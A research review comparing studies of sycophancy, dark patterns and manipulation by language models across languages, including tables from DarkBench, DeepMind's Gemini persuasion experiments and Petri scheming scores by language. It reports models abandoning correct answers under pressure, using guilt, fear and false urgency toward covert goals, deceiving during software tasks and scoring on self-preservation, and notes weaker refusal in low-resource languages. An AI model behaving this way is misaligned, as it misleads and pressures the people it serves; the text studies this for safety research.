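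|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kept | Robust | 24.5 | 40.8 | 60.5 |
| Correct | Changed | True sycophancy | 23.4 | 22.9 | 16.5 |
| Wrong | Kept | Honest uncertainty | 11.0 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Wrong | Changed | Uninformed deference | 41.2 | 26.9 | 14.7 |

Llama changed its answer in about 65% of trials, but in nearly two thirds of those its original answer was wrong. An ordinary sycophancy rate would count these changes together with changes from correct answers. Changing a wrong answer isn't always a failure, since in 40% to 45% of the trials labelled uninformed deference, the model switched to the correct answer.

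The next table counts only questions that the model had answered correctly, and shows how often it then changed its answer.

| Model and questions | English (%) | Spanish (%) | French (%) | Russian (%) | Chinese (%) | Japanese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 51.3 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 52.6 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| Llama, Global MMLU | 67.9 | 68.8 | 60.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 64.3 | 30.0 | 45.9 | 39.3 | 21.8 | 10.4 |
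| Qwen, Global MMLU | 62.7 | 40.1 | 51.2 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 25.6 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Global MMLU | 25.3 | 13.9 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Qwen yielded most in English, where it was also most accurate, and least in Japanese, where it was least accurate, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the pattern. Perhaps Qwen follows all instructions more readily in English, including instructions to reconsider, but Pokharel and Agrawal did not test this. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of yielding varied across languages by only nine points on TruthfulQA. It varied more on Global MMLU, where the rate in Japanese was about twice the rate in Spanish.

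The type of challenge mattered too. GPT-5.4 mini gave up 38.7% of its correct TruthfulQA answers when the user simply said they were wrong, but no more than 17.1% under any other kind of pressure. Llama was most vulnerable to the emotional appeal. A cross-language comparison using only one kind of challenge might rank these models differently.

The samples are small. Qwen's Japanese rate on TruthfulQA comes from 60 correctly answered questions. The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the four challenges to each question as independent trials. Still, the 54-point gap between English and Japanese is far too large to be due to chance, and Global MMLU shows a gap in the same direction.

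A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. A model that reliably answered a third of the questions on a four-option test and guessed the rest would score 50%, which is Llama's average on Global MMLU. A third of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, which are reasonable to abandon. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy is nearly 80%, so guessing affects its figures much less.

Pokharel and Agrawal's evidence that models yielded more in languages where they were more accurate is weak. They report positive correlations for every model on both sets of questions, but with only six languages, each correlation is fragile. The rates in the paper's own tables give a slightly negative correlation for GPT-5.4 mini on Global MMLU (about −0.15, where the paper reports 0.83), and a further analysis in the paper found little consistent association. It is safer to conclude that greater accuracy in a language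 did not reliably make these models yield less.

Measurements of models' internal activations also support this. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found little overlap between the activation direction linked to giving in and the directions that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. It concludes that factual accuracy and resistance to deference come from related but distinct mechanisms.

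### Reasoning in English before answering

Models often perform best in English, so Pokharel and Agrawal asked them to reason briefly in English before giving a final answer. They compared this with asking the models to reason step by step in the language of the question. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often models abandoned correct answers.

| Model | TruthfulQA, question's language | TruthfulQA, English | Global MMLU, question's language | Global MMLU, English |
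|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −22.0 | −22.6 | −28.0 | −22.9 |
| Qwen | −24.9 | −26.7 | −32.9 | −34.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −14.7 | −18.2 | −13.2 | −16.4 |

Reasoning in English cut Qwen's average sycophancy rate on TruthfulQA from 35.3% to 8.6%. But most of the benefit came from reasoning itself, since using English lowered the rate by less than four more points in five of the six comparisons and made Llama more sycophantic in the sixth. Qwen is also most sycophantic when questioned in English, so English itself is unlikely to explain the improvement.

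Part of the gain may also come from better answers, since a model may be less likely to abandon a correct answer after working out why it is right. Without pressure, reasoning in English raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on Global MMLU from 79.5% to 87.8% but slightly lowered it on TruthfulQA.

Telling models not to change an answer just because someone disagreed reduced sycophancy in Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini, but it barely affected Llama and slightly raised its sycophancy rate on TruthfulQA. Choosing the best remedy for each of the four outcomes reduced sycophancy by at most 0.4 points more than applying the single best remedy everywhere, although Pokharel and Agrawal had expected different failures to need different remedies. Separating the outcomes helps explain why models yield, but so far it has made little difference to how researchers treat the problem.

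### Misleading hints and English training

Other studies don't make this split, and their results depend heavily on the questions used. In *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) gave three open models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They compared English test sets with multilingual versions, which together covered 11 languages. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions, the share of answers that followed the user's suggestion rose from 44% in English to 59% in the multilingual version for Llama 3 8B, from 41% to 54% for Qwen3 8B, and from 50% to 59% for Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics problems, the share rose by 6 to 13 percentage points.

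The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the researchers selected questions on which a hint changed a model's answer. They also counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as sycophancy if the new answer matched the hint.

Ranaldi and Pucci then trained the models to choose between asking for clarification, going along with the user and contradicting the user. They report that training on English examples carried over to other languages. On the multilingual version of MMLU-Redux, sycophancy rates fell by 75% to 78%, to between 12% and 15%, compared with a reduction of 73% to 82% in English. Similarly, in the refusal experiments, English-only training removed most but not all of the harmful answers in other languages.

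The paper reports separate results by language only for an experiment that added training examples in Italian, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. Llama's rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 78% to 12% on questions paired across English and Italian, and from 91% to 24% on questions paired across English and Swahili. Swahili was the worst of the four languages both before and after training, even though the training included it.

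### Opinions from tweets and Indian scenarios

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three closed models with 353 opinions taken from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism. GPT-4o translated the prompts. The models could agree, disagree or stay neutral, and the table shows how often they agreed.

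| Model | English (%) | Arabic (%) | Chinese (%) | French (%) | Portuguese (%) | Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.1 | 20.7 | 8.2 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.8 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.0 | 35.7 | 42.8 | 43.3 | 2.0 | 34.8 |

All three models agreed far more often in Arabic than in English. However, each prompt attributed the opinion to a friend of the user, so the models weren't yielding to the user's own view. A model might also reasonably share some of the opinions, such as that men and women should have equal rights. Showing sycophancy would require giving each model the opposite opinion too and checking whether it agreed with both.

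Claude agreed with 73 opinions and disagreed with 96 in Arabic, compared with 11 and 14 in English. It took sides much more often in Arabic, but when it did take a side, the share of agreement was nearly the same in both languages. GPT-4o mini's results look more like sycophancy, since it agreed with 160 opinions in Arabic and disagreed with none.

Gemini agreed with 34.8% of the opinions in Spanish and 2.0% in Portuguese. Both languages have plenty of text, so a shortage of it is unlikely to explain the difference. Translation may explain part of it. In the one opinion that Aldahlawi and colleagues print in all six languages, the Spanish version lacks the question asking for the model's view. People directly checked the automated judge's verdicts only in English and Arabic.

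In Hindi, a prompt's cultural content seems to affect sycophancy more than its language does. Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, asked four open models to choose between a sycophantic reply and a principled one. Their sycophancy rates were 12 to 16 points higher on Hindi prompts with Indian cultural settings than on the English originals. Sattigeri also tested literal Hindi translations on one model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B. These raised its rate by 2 points, and cultural adaptation added another 14.

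Each set had only 50 prompts, so those 2 points represent one prompt and the 14 points represent seven. Sattigeri also did not test the Indian scenarios in English, so the adapted scenarios may have made sycophantic replies more likely in any language. The largest differences were on requests for advice, where Qwen's rate rose by 20 points and Mistral's by 25, but there were only 20 of those prompts.

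Style can also affect the result. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, found that a sophisticated tone made some open models defer more than an explicit claim to expertise did. Deference also differed between regional varieties of Spanish and of Portuguese, so a translator's choice of tone could create an apparent difference between languages. But each model's weak subjects stayed much the same across languages, so not everything depends on wording.

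### Comparing the same languages and measures

Shah and colleagues find more sycophancy in languages with little text, while Pokharel and Agrawal find that Qwen yields most in English. Pokharel and Agrawal tested six languages, all in Shah and colleagues' high-resource tier, so their results neither support nor contradict a gap between Spanish and Khmer. Shah and colleagues' tables give only averages for each tier, so they don't show whether Qwen also agreed more in English than in Japanese on their prompts.

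Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the results show that they measure different things. In the high-resource languages, Shah and colleagues found Llama slightly less sycophantic than Qwen (24.1% against 26.3%). Pokharel and Agrawal found Llama much more likely than Qwen to abandon a correct answer, both on TruthfulQA (48.6% against 35.3%) and on Global MMLU (63.7% against 42.5%). Whether a model prefers a fixed reply that agrees with an opinion is apparently a poor predictor of whether it will keep a correct answer when challenged.

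The findings on English conflict more directly. Ranaldi and Pucci found that models followed users' hints more often on multilingual test sets than on English ones, whereas Pokharel and Agrawal found that Qwen held to its answers most often outside English. The models and languages only partly match, but the distinction between knowledge and robustness is a likely explanation. A model that can't answer a question correctly in Swahili will follow hints more often, even if it holds to its correct answers just as reliably as in English. Pokharel and Agrawal excluded such cases from their per-language rates, and their challenges contained no hints.

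Sycophancy varies a great deal across widely used languages but in no consistent direction, and models are not reliably least sycophantic in English. For languages with less text, the evidence points more consistently towards greater sycophancy, as in the Swahili results and the low-resource gaps of 7 to 25 points in four of Shah and colleagues' models. None of that evidence separates models that had the relevant knowledge from models that lacked it, so weaker knowledge could account for much of the greater sycophancy.

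## Manipulation measured in benchmarks and with human participants

Researchers have measured manipulation itself in two main ways. Benchmarks count manipulative replies to a set of prompts. Experiments with human participants also record whether people change their minds after talking to a model. The largest such experiment, by Google DeepMind, included nearly 2,800 people in India. It found clear differences between countries, which are easily mistaken for differences between languages.

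### Replies to adversarial prompts

Web designers use the term "dark pattern" for a feature that steers users against their own intentions, usually for profit. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to chatbots in *DarkBench*. They wrote prompts meant to draw out six patterns, used language models to generate more in the same style, and had 660 prompts after reviewing the results. Fourteen models, all now old, answered each prompt once. Three automated judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) checked the 9,240 replies for the patterns.

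| Pattern | What counts | Average (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79 | 52–94 |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77 | 41–97 |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55 | 15–86 |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person | 35 | 1–76 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29 | 1–64 |
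| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's views | 13 | 1–32 |

The judges found dark patterns in 48% of conversations, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Because the prompts were adversarial, 48% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter these patterns.

The categories also only partly match manipulation. Harmful generation is a failure to refuse rather than manipulation. Sneaking includes any change of meaning, so a model that summarises a text badly by mistake would count as sneaking. In a language that a model writes poorly, such mistakes could raise the sneaking rate even if the model was no more manipulative.

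Because the benchmark also measures refusal failures, they can be roughly compared with the other patterns. Across the 14 models, the rate of harmful generation correlates at about 0.65 with the average rate of the other five patterns (calculated from the paper's table). But four of the models are versions of Anthropic's Claude, which have low rates on both. Among the other ten, the correlation is about −0.1. GPT-4o, for example, produced harmful content for 80% of the relevant prompts but had the lowest sneaking rate of all the models.

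Kran and colleagues suggest that a developer's general attitude to safety explains why models from the same company have similar rates. This explanation would fit the Claude results. It would also mean that refusal and the other patterns are correlated because the same people worked on both, not because one behaviour depends on the other.

The judges mostly agreed on how model families compared, but Gemini rated its own family's replies as less biased towards their brand than the other two judges did. The paper's main text doesn't state the language of the prompts. Its examples are in English, and it reports results by model and pattern, not by language.

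### Replies to everyday questions

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), an audit published in April 2026, comes closer to normal use. It took 40 questions from Reddit communities on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, varying the simulated user's style of response. Half of the combinations tested instructed the model to be persuasive, and the other half gave it only minimal instructions.

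Of the 7,657 replies written without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique. The researchers counted 40 techniques, and the most common were appeals to logic, in 68.9% of replies, and framing, in 34.3%. By this standard, a chatbot that harmlessly explained why the free photo-storage plan would suit a user was persuading them.

People used the techniques most like manipulative cues more often than the models did. Appeals to negative emotion were about ten percentage points more common in 372 popular Reddit comments than in the models' replies to the same questions. The commenters also used time pressure and threats, which were rare or absent in the models' replies. Only 63.4% of the comments contained any technique, but the comments were probably shorter than the models' replies and so had less room for one.

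Topic affected the results much more than the user's style did. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement can be support or pressure depending on the situation, and the audit did not distinguish between the two.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the techniques, and Poungpeth and colleagues tested it against two experts. On 53 replies, the experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.847 when every label counted equally, but 0.597 when every technique counted equally. They therefore agreed less on the less common techniques, which include the ones that matter most for manipulation. The questions came from English-language communities, so the audit measures everyday persuasion in English.

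### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. The US had 3,749 participants, the UK 3,590 and India 2,762. The experiments ranged in size from 838 people (health in India) to 1,362 (public policy in the US).

Each participant first marked an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the opinion was about a national issue, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. In the finance experiments, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

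They then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the first, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and was instructed to use specific manipulative cues. In the second, it had the covert goal but was not instructed to use cues, and it was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Participants in both conditions exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The third group, a control, read static cards instead.

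The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a biased chatbot with biased reading material and don't show how either compares with balanced information.

Afterwards, participants marked their opinion again and made two decisions with apparent consequences. One was whether to do something free, such as sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. The other was whether to use money from their bonus to make a donation, invest, or pay for a trial of the supplement.

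### How often the model used manipulative cues

An automated judge checked the model's replies for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, casting doubt on the user's perception, and casting doubt on the sources around them. Akbulut and colleagues used the judge only for public policy, the domain in which they had validated it. They also ran simulated conversations in which another model played the participant. The table shows the share of replies with at least one cue.

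| Instructions to the model | Real participants (%) | Simulated participants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a covert goal using cues | 30.3 | 64.5 |
| Pursue a covert goal | 8.8 | 22.3 |
| Help the person decide | not tested | 1.9 |

Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning were the most common cues with real participants. The researchers attribute the higher rates in simulations to differences in how real and simulated people respond. The instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers could prompt the model more aggressively in simulations than was ethical with real people.

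The model in the top row was told to use guilt and fear and could have declined, so that row partly measures refusal. The middle row is a better test of manipulation restraint, because the model used cues without being asked to. The bottom row is closest to ordinary advice. Its 1.9% rate is low, but it comes from one model in one domain, with no real users.

At rates that low, the judge's errors matter. On clear examples labelled by experts, its accuracy was 94.8%, its precision 92.8% (the share of the cues it reported that were real) and its recall 93.8% (the share of real cues it found). These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the clean examples. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of ordinary replies, since it flagged only 1.9% of them in total, but some of those flags could still be false alarms. If a future study found cues in 2% of English replies and 4% of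 Swahili ones, the whole difference could be due to the judge making slightly more errors in Swahili.

The judge did much worse on a set of borderline replies, where its accuracy against ordinary human raters was 57.3%. Experts who reviewed a small sample of these replies agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance (0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa) and with the ordinary raters no more than chance (−0.046). Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge identifies manipulation more consistently than untrained people do. It could equally mean that nobody yet has a reliable way to classify borderline replies.

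### Whether people changed their minds

The researchers tracked two kinds of belief change. A belief was strengthened if a participant who began neutral or on the model's side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the model's end of the scale. A belief switched if a participant who began on the other side crossed the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 would count. The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

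| Domain and outcome | Cards (%) | Covert goal only (%) | Told to use cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: switched sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: switched sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for advice | 17 | 19 | 20 |
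| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: switched sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for advice | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 327 participants switched sides after talking to the model that was told to use cues and 175 did not, while 153 card readers switched and 282 did not. The odds ratio is therefore

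(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 3.44

This doesn't mean that 3.4 times as many people switched. The share rose from 35% to 65%, which is less than double.

The chatbot clearly outperformed the cards on both belief measures in public policy and finance. Its effects on behaviour were smaller. More participants signed petitions and invested their bonuses, but the differences in donations, requests for advice and supplement purchases could be due to chance. The petition result may partly reflect the change in beliefs, because the researchers always offered participants the petition that matched their final opinion.

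In health, the model given only a covert goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of the work, they and King (2026) describe the model as least effective in health. That ranking depends heavily on how often the cards strengthened beliefs in each domain. When told to use cues, the model strengthened beliefs in 59% of eligible participants in health and 49% in finance. Finance has the much larger odds ratio because its cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs, while the health cards strengthened 58%. The finance cards were written as analysts' opinions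 and the health cards as reviews from focus groups. The researchers acknowledge that the cards may explain some of the differences between domains.

They also call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. A participant who moved money into the stable fund after a sound explanation of risk counts the same as one who moved it because the model frightened them.

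### More cues without more influence

In public policy, the model told to use cues did so in 30.3% of its replies, more than three times as often as the model with only a covert goal. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two. This is the main evidence that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy.

The evidence is less clear outside public policy. Telling the model to use cues strengthened more beliefs in finance and health, and it raised the share of people who switched sides in health from 41% to 55%. Nobody counted cues in those domains, so it is unclear whether they caused the extra influence. Only the model without cues was told not to deceive anyone, so some of the extra influence in health could also have come from false claims about the supplements.

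Individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. The direction of causation is also uncertain. A model might appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked.

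Comparing cue counts between languages therefore doesn't show whether a model influences speakers of one language more than another. If Gemini used twice as many cues in Bengali as in English, Bengali speakers would have suffered more process harm, but they might not have changed their minds any more often. The same number of cues could also have more effect on people who have fewer other sources in their language.

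### India compared with the United States and the United Kingdom

All twelve outcomes differed between at least two of the countries. India differed significantly from the other two in 22 of 24 comparisons. The US and the UK did not differ significantly in seven of twelve, according to the paper's table, though its text gives nine of 14. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about public policy and health, but more likely to take the actions the researchers offered, both free and paid.

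Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not generalise to another, which is well supported. It's much less clear that the model manipulated people differently across regions, because the researchers pooled the conditions for these comparisons, apparently including the participants who only read cards. If people in the Indian sample were more willing to sign petitions or request advice regardless of condition, the pooled figures would show a national difference that had nothing to do with the chatbot.

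The experiments also differed in content between countries. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, which participants elsewhere did not, and they chose between different funds. They could donate from a bonus of ₹180, compared with $3 or £3 elsewhere, and giving up a tenth of it may not feel like the same sacrifice. But in the health experiments, the paper lists a single set of supplements for all three countries, and India still differed from both of the others on every outcome, so different topics can't explain all of the differences between countries.

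Language remains a possible explanation, but neither the paper nor King names the language of the Indian conversations. The paper prints the Indian policy arguments, petitions and fund descriptions in English, with rupee signs and references to the price of petrol. The conversations were therefore most likely in English, though the printed text could be the English version of materials that participants saw in Hindi or another language.

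The study cannot isolate the effect of language, whether the Indian conversations were in English or Hindi. If they were in English, the conversations in all three countries were in the same language, so there is no comparison between languages. If they were in Hindi, the language changed along with the country, the participants, the payments and most of the topics, so nobody could tell which of these mattered.

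Many people in India use English at work and another language at home. Someone in Kolkata might ask a chatbot about investments in English one day and in Bengali the next. The person, country and culture stay the same, so any difference in how often the model uses guilt or false urgency would come from the language. An average for India would hide that difference, along with any difference between Hindi and languages with much less text, such as Odia or Assamese, where refusal and resistance to sycophancy would be more likely to weaken.

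### Which languages the tests cover

None of these three projects was designed to compare languages, and none estimates how often models use manipulative cues in a low-resource language. DarkBench and the audit of everyday replies appear to be entirely in English, and the DeepMind experiments probably are too.

In their review of earlier work, Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench and five other benchmarks for deception, manipulation and related behaviour. One of them, PersuSafety, is partly a test of refusal, because it tests whether models decline unethical persuasion tasks. Akbulut and colleagues separate benchmarks that use a single reply from those that use longer conversations, and criticise the benchmarks for relying on artificial situations. They don't mention which languages the benchmarks cover, but this is only weak evidence that multilingual tests are rare, because a review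 organised this way could easily include one without identifying it as multilingual.

The same review notes that earlier persuasion experiments with human participants mostly used samples from the US and the UK. One exception is a study of voters in the US, Canada and Poland, where models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence. The Polish conversations may well have been in Polish, but the study measured persuasion, not manipulative cues. Comparing Poland with the US also has the same problem as comparing India with the US.

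For now, the closest multilingual evidence comes from the sycophancy studies, which cover only a small part of what DarkBench or DeepMind's judge measures. DeepMind uses its method to test models before release, including Gemini 3 Pro, and has added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks for severe risk. King writes that manipulation varies heavily "by topic, culture and context", but does not mention language. DeepMind has published the materials needed to repeat the experiments. Other researchers could translate these materials, but they would have to validate the judge again in each new language.

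## What refusal failures predict for manipulation restraint

None of the studies described so far measured both refusal and manipulation in the same models and languages. They therefore can't show directly whether a model that refuses fewer harmful requests in Swahili than in English is also more likely to pressure a Swahili speaker who asks for ordinary advice. Any answer has to rely on indirect evidence and some guesswork.

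### The steps from refusal to restraint

The argument starts from the finding that many models refuse less reliably in some low-resource languages. But it applies only to some models, because others hardly ever fail in any language, and Grok fails most often in English.

The prediction also requires that the failures come from the model's training, not from bad translations or a weak judge. The evidence mostly supports this, since training on refusals in more languages usually reduced harmful answers.

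The next step is to infer that developers teach models to avoid manipulation in the same training stage as refusal, and mostly in English. Outsiders can't tell how much of the preference data concerns manipulation. A model may avoid guilt trips because its developer wrote examples against them, because raters disliked them, or because its training demonstrations happened to be polite.

Finally, the prediction assumes that whatever a model lacks in Swahili that makes refusal fail is also something it needs to refrain from manipulation. This is the prediction's most important assumption, and nobody has tested it. There is some reason to doubt it even without a change of language. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings, including negotiations. The average correlation between rankings in different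 settings was only 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. If manipulation in one task predicts manipulation in another so poorly, refusal may predict it even less well. However, the study compares models' ranks, and a model could become more manipulative in Swahili in all six settings without changing its rank.

### Thin training data

On the coverage account, restraint weakens in languages where a model has had little training. Without enough examples of good replies, the model relies on patterns from pretraining, which may well be worse. In the audit of everyday replies, people's Reddit comments appealed to negative emotion more often than the models' replies did, which suggests that later training removes some of what models learn from the web. But a model that saw little advertising or argument in Khmer during pretraining may not have learned many manipulative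 patterns in Khmer.

The sycophancy results best support this account. Shah and colleagues found that the gap in sycophancy between well-served and barely covered languages was about as large on neutral topics as on dangerous ones, so good behaviour can apparently weaken even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The gap also nearly vanished where developers had catered for the languages, though noise in the scores may partly explain this.

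One small study scored manipulation itself in several languages. Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with Petri, a tool in which one model holds conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour and another scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. Average scores for emotional manipulation were:

| English | Chinese | Portuguese | Spanish | Arabic | Vietnamese |
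|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 1.89 | 2.28 | 2.56 | 2.61 | 2.83 |

English and Chinese, which probably dominate Qwen's training data, have the lowest scores, as the coverage account predicts. But every average is a multiple of one eighteenth, so each may come from as few as 18 conversations. Spanish and Portuguese are also high-resource languages by most definitions, so the study provides little evidence about low-resource languages such as Swahili. Gemini models translated the instructions, played the user and judged the results. The model playing the user may have pushed harder in some languages, or the judge may have scored some languages more harshly.

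Truong and colleagues also report that scores across five kinds of bad behaviour averaged 34.2% higher in languages other than English and Chinese. Much of the difference comes from self-preservation, where Vietnamese scored 4.4 and English 1.0. Without that category, the difference is about 18%.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tests part of the coverage account. It measured deception by seven models during software work and found similar overall rates in Chinese and English, as expected for two languages with plenty of text. But some models' rates differed greatly between the two languages, which the amount of text alone can't easily explain.

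*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) asked two models to write misinformation. This mainly tests refusal, though the text would mislead readers. Both models complied least often in English, and Llama complied with more than 97% of requests in Nepali. But GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in other non-English languages, even though Igbo probably had the least training text of the languages tested. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may be more inclined to refuse when its knowledge is poor. A model that writes a language badly might also produce short, plain advice with few manipulative cues. So if the coverage account is right, the cue rate may still peak in languages a model writes moderately well, as harm from translation attacks seems to.

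### A harm signal that falls short

The activation studies suggest a different reason for refusal failures. On the threshold account, the model registers the harm in a Swahili request, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. This would explain why Aziz and colleagues could restore many refusals with a few dozen examples per language. Examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in the others for Gemma, but much less well for Llama.

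The photo-storage question should have a low harmfulness score in both English and Swahili. If a developer lowered the threshold below that score, the model would just refuse to discuss subscriptions. If the threshold account fully explains a model's refusal failures, those failures give no reason to expect its ordinary advice to be more manipulative.

The exception is an explicit instruction to manipulate, such as a company telling its chatbot to frighten customers into renewing. If the instruction is in Swahili, its harmfulness score may be too low to trigger a refusal, and the chatbot may obey. But a company that serves several countries may write its instructions in English even if its customers write in Swahili. The harmful text would then be in the language where recognition works best, so the chatbot could refuse more often than tests with translated requests suggest. This is an inference,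 since none of the studies tested conversations with instructions in one language and user messages in another.

Restraint could also have its own internal signal. As a model writes a sentence that invents a deadline, its activations might reflect the problem and steer it towards something else. Researchers would have to look for this signal in replies instead of requests. If the signal were present but weak in Swahili, a small adjustment might restore restraint, much as recalibration restored refusal. This approach would not work if there were no such signal.

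### Restraint as a property of the reply

Under the output-property account, restraint from manipulation is similar to avoiding toxic text. Li and colleagues reduced toxicity in 17 languages using only English examples, because the languages shared the neurons that promoted toxic words. If restraint works the same way, training in English would protect speakers of many other languages, and a model's low refusal rate in Swahili would overstate the risk of manipulation in its Swahili advice.

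But the toxicity experiment included no low-resource languages, so applying its results to Swahili is an extrapolation. The RefusEU results also suggest that refusal may not transfer much worse than low toxicity does.

The comparison with toxicity also fits some manipulative cues better than others. Of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted, maligning a group of people is the closest to toxic text. But to avoid false urgency, a model has to track whether it has grounds for a claim, and suppressing hostile words would not help with that. So if restraint transfers the way low toxicity does, maligning should stay rare in low-resource languages, while false urgency and false promises may become more common.

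### Predictions for three kinds of conversation

The table shows how often a model would use manipulative cues under each account, compared with a conversation entirely in English. All of these predictions are inferences.

| Account | High-resource language, such as Spanish | Low-resource language, such as Swahili | Swahili mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About the same | Clearly more often | More often, because safety data probably contains little mixed text |
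| Threshold | About the same | About the same in ordinary advice, but more often if told in Swahili to manipulate | About the same in ordinary advice, and also if told in English to manipulate |
| Output-property | About the same | Slightly more often, mainly for cues that depend on facts | About the same |

Most multilingual work covers languages like Spanish, where tests can't separate the accounts. Testing ordinary advice in Swahili would separate the coverage account from the other two. Researchers would have to compare instructed with uninstructed manipulation, and count each cue separately, to tell those two apart. More than one account could be partly right, for example if a model lacks training examples in Swahili and also registers harm weakly in that language.

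### More cues with less influence

A model that writes poor Swahili might use more manipulative cues in Swahili than in English and still change fewer minds. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models wrote longer, more complex messages than people paid to persuade, and expressed more conviction. It lists these features among the likely reasons the models were more persuasive. A model may lose some of these features in a language it writes badly. Vij and colleagues report that graders found the supporting information in Persian replies worse than in English ones.

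Suppose a model uses cues in 10% of English conversations, and they change the minds of one in five people who encounter them. In Swahili, it uses cues in 15% of conversations, but they change the minds of only one in ten.

| Per 1,000 conversations | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a manipulative cue | 100 | 150 |
| People swayed by it | 20 | 15 |

In this invented case, English looks worse when judged by changed minds alone, and Swahili looks worse when judged by cues alone. The opposite result is also possible. A reasoned argument takes more fluency than a one-sentence appeal to guilt, so a model with poor Swahili might lose its ability to inform people before it loses its ability to pressure them.

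### Who is exposed

Combined scores, such as the 79% for GPT-4, are a poor basis for predicting manipulation because someone who asks for advice in Zulu usually asks only once and in that language alone. The average rate for a single attempt in the user's language is more relevant.

The number of people who use the language matters too. If cue rates were five percentage points higher in a language with a million chatbot conversations a day, 50,000 more conversations a day would contain a cue. The users wouldn't have asked for anything harmful, so a filter that checks requests wouldn't catch the problem. A filter that checks replies might, but only if it could recognise manipulation in that language.

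### Courtesy that looks like pressure

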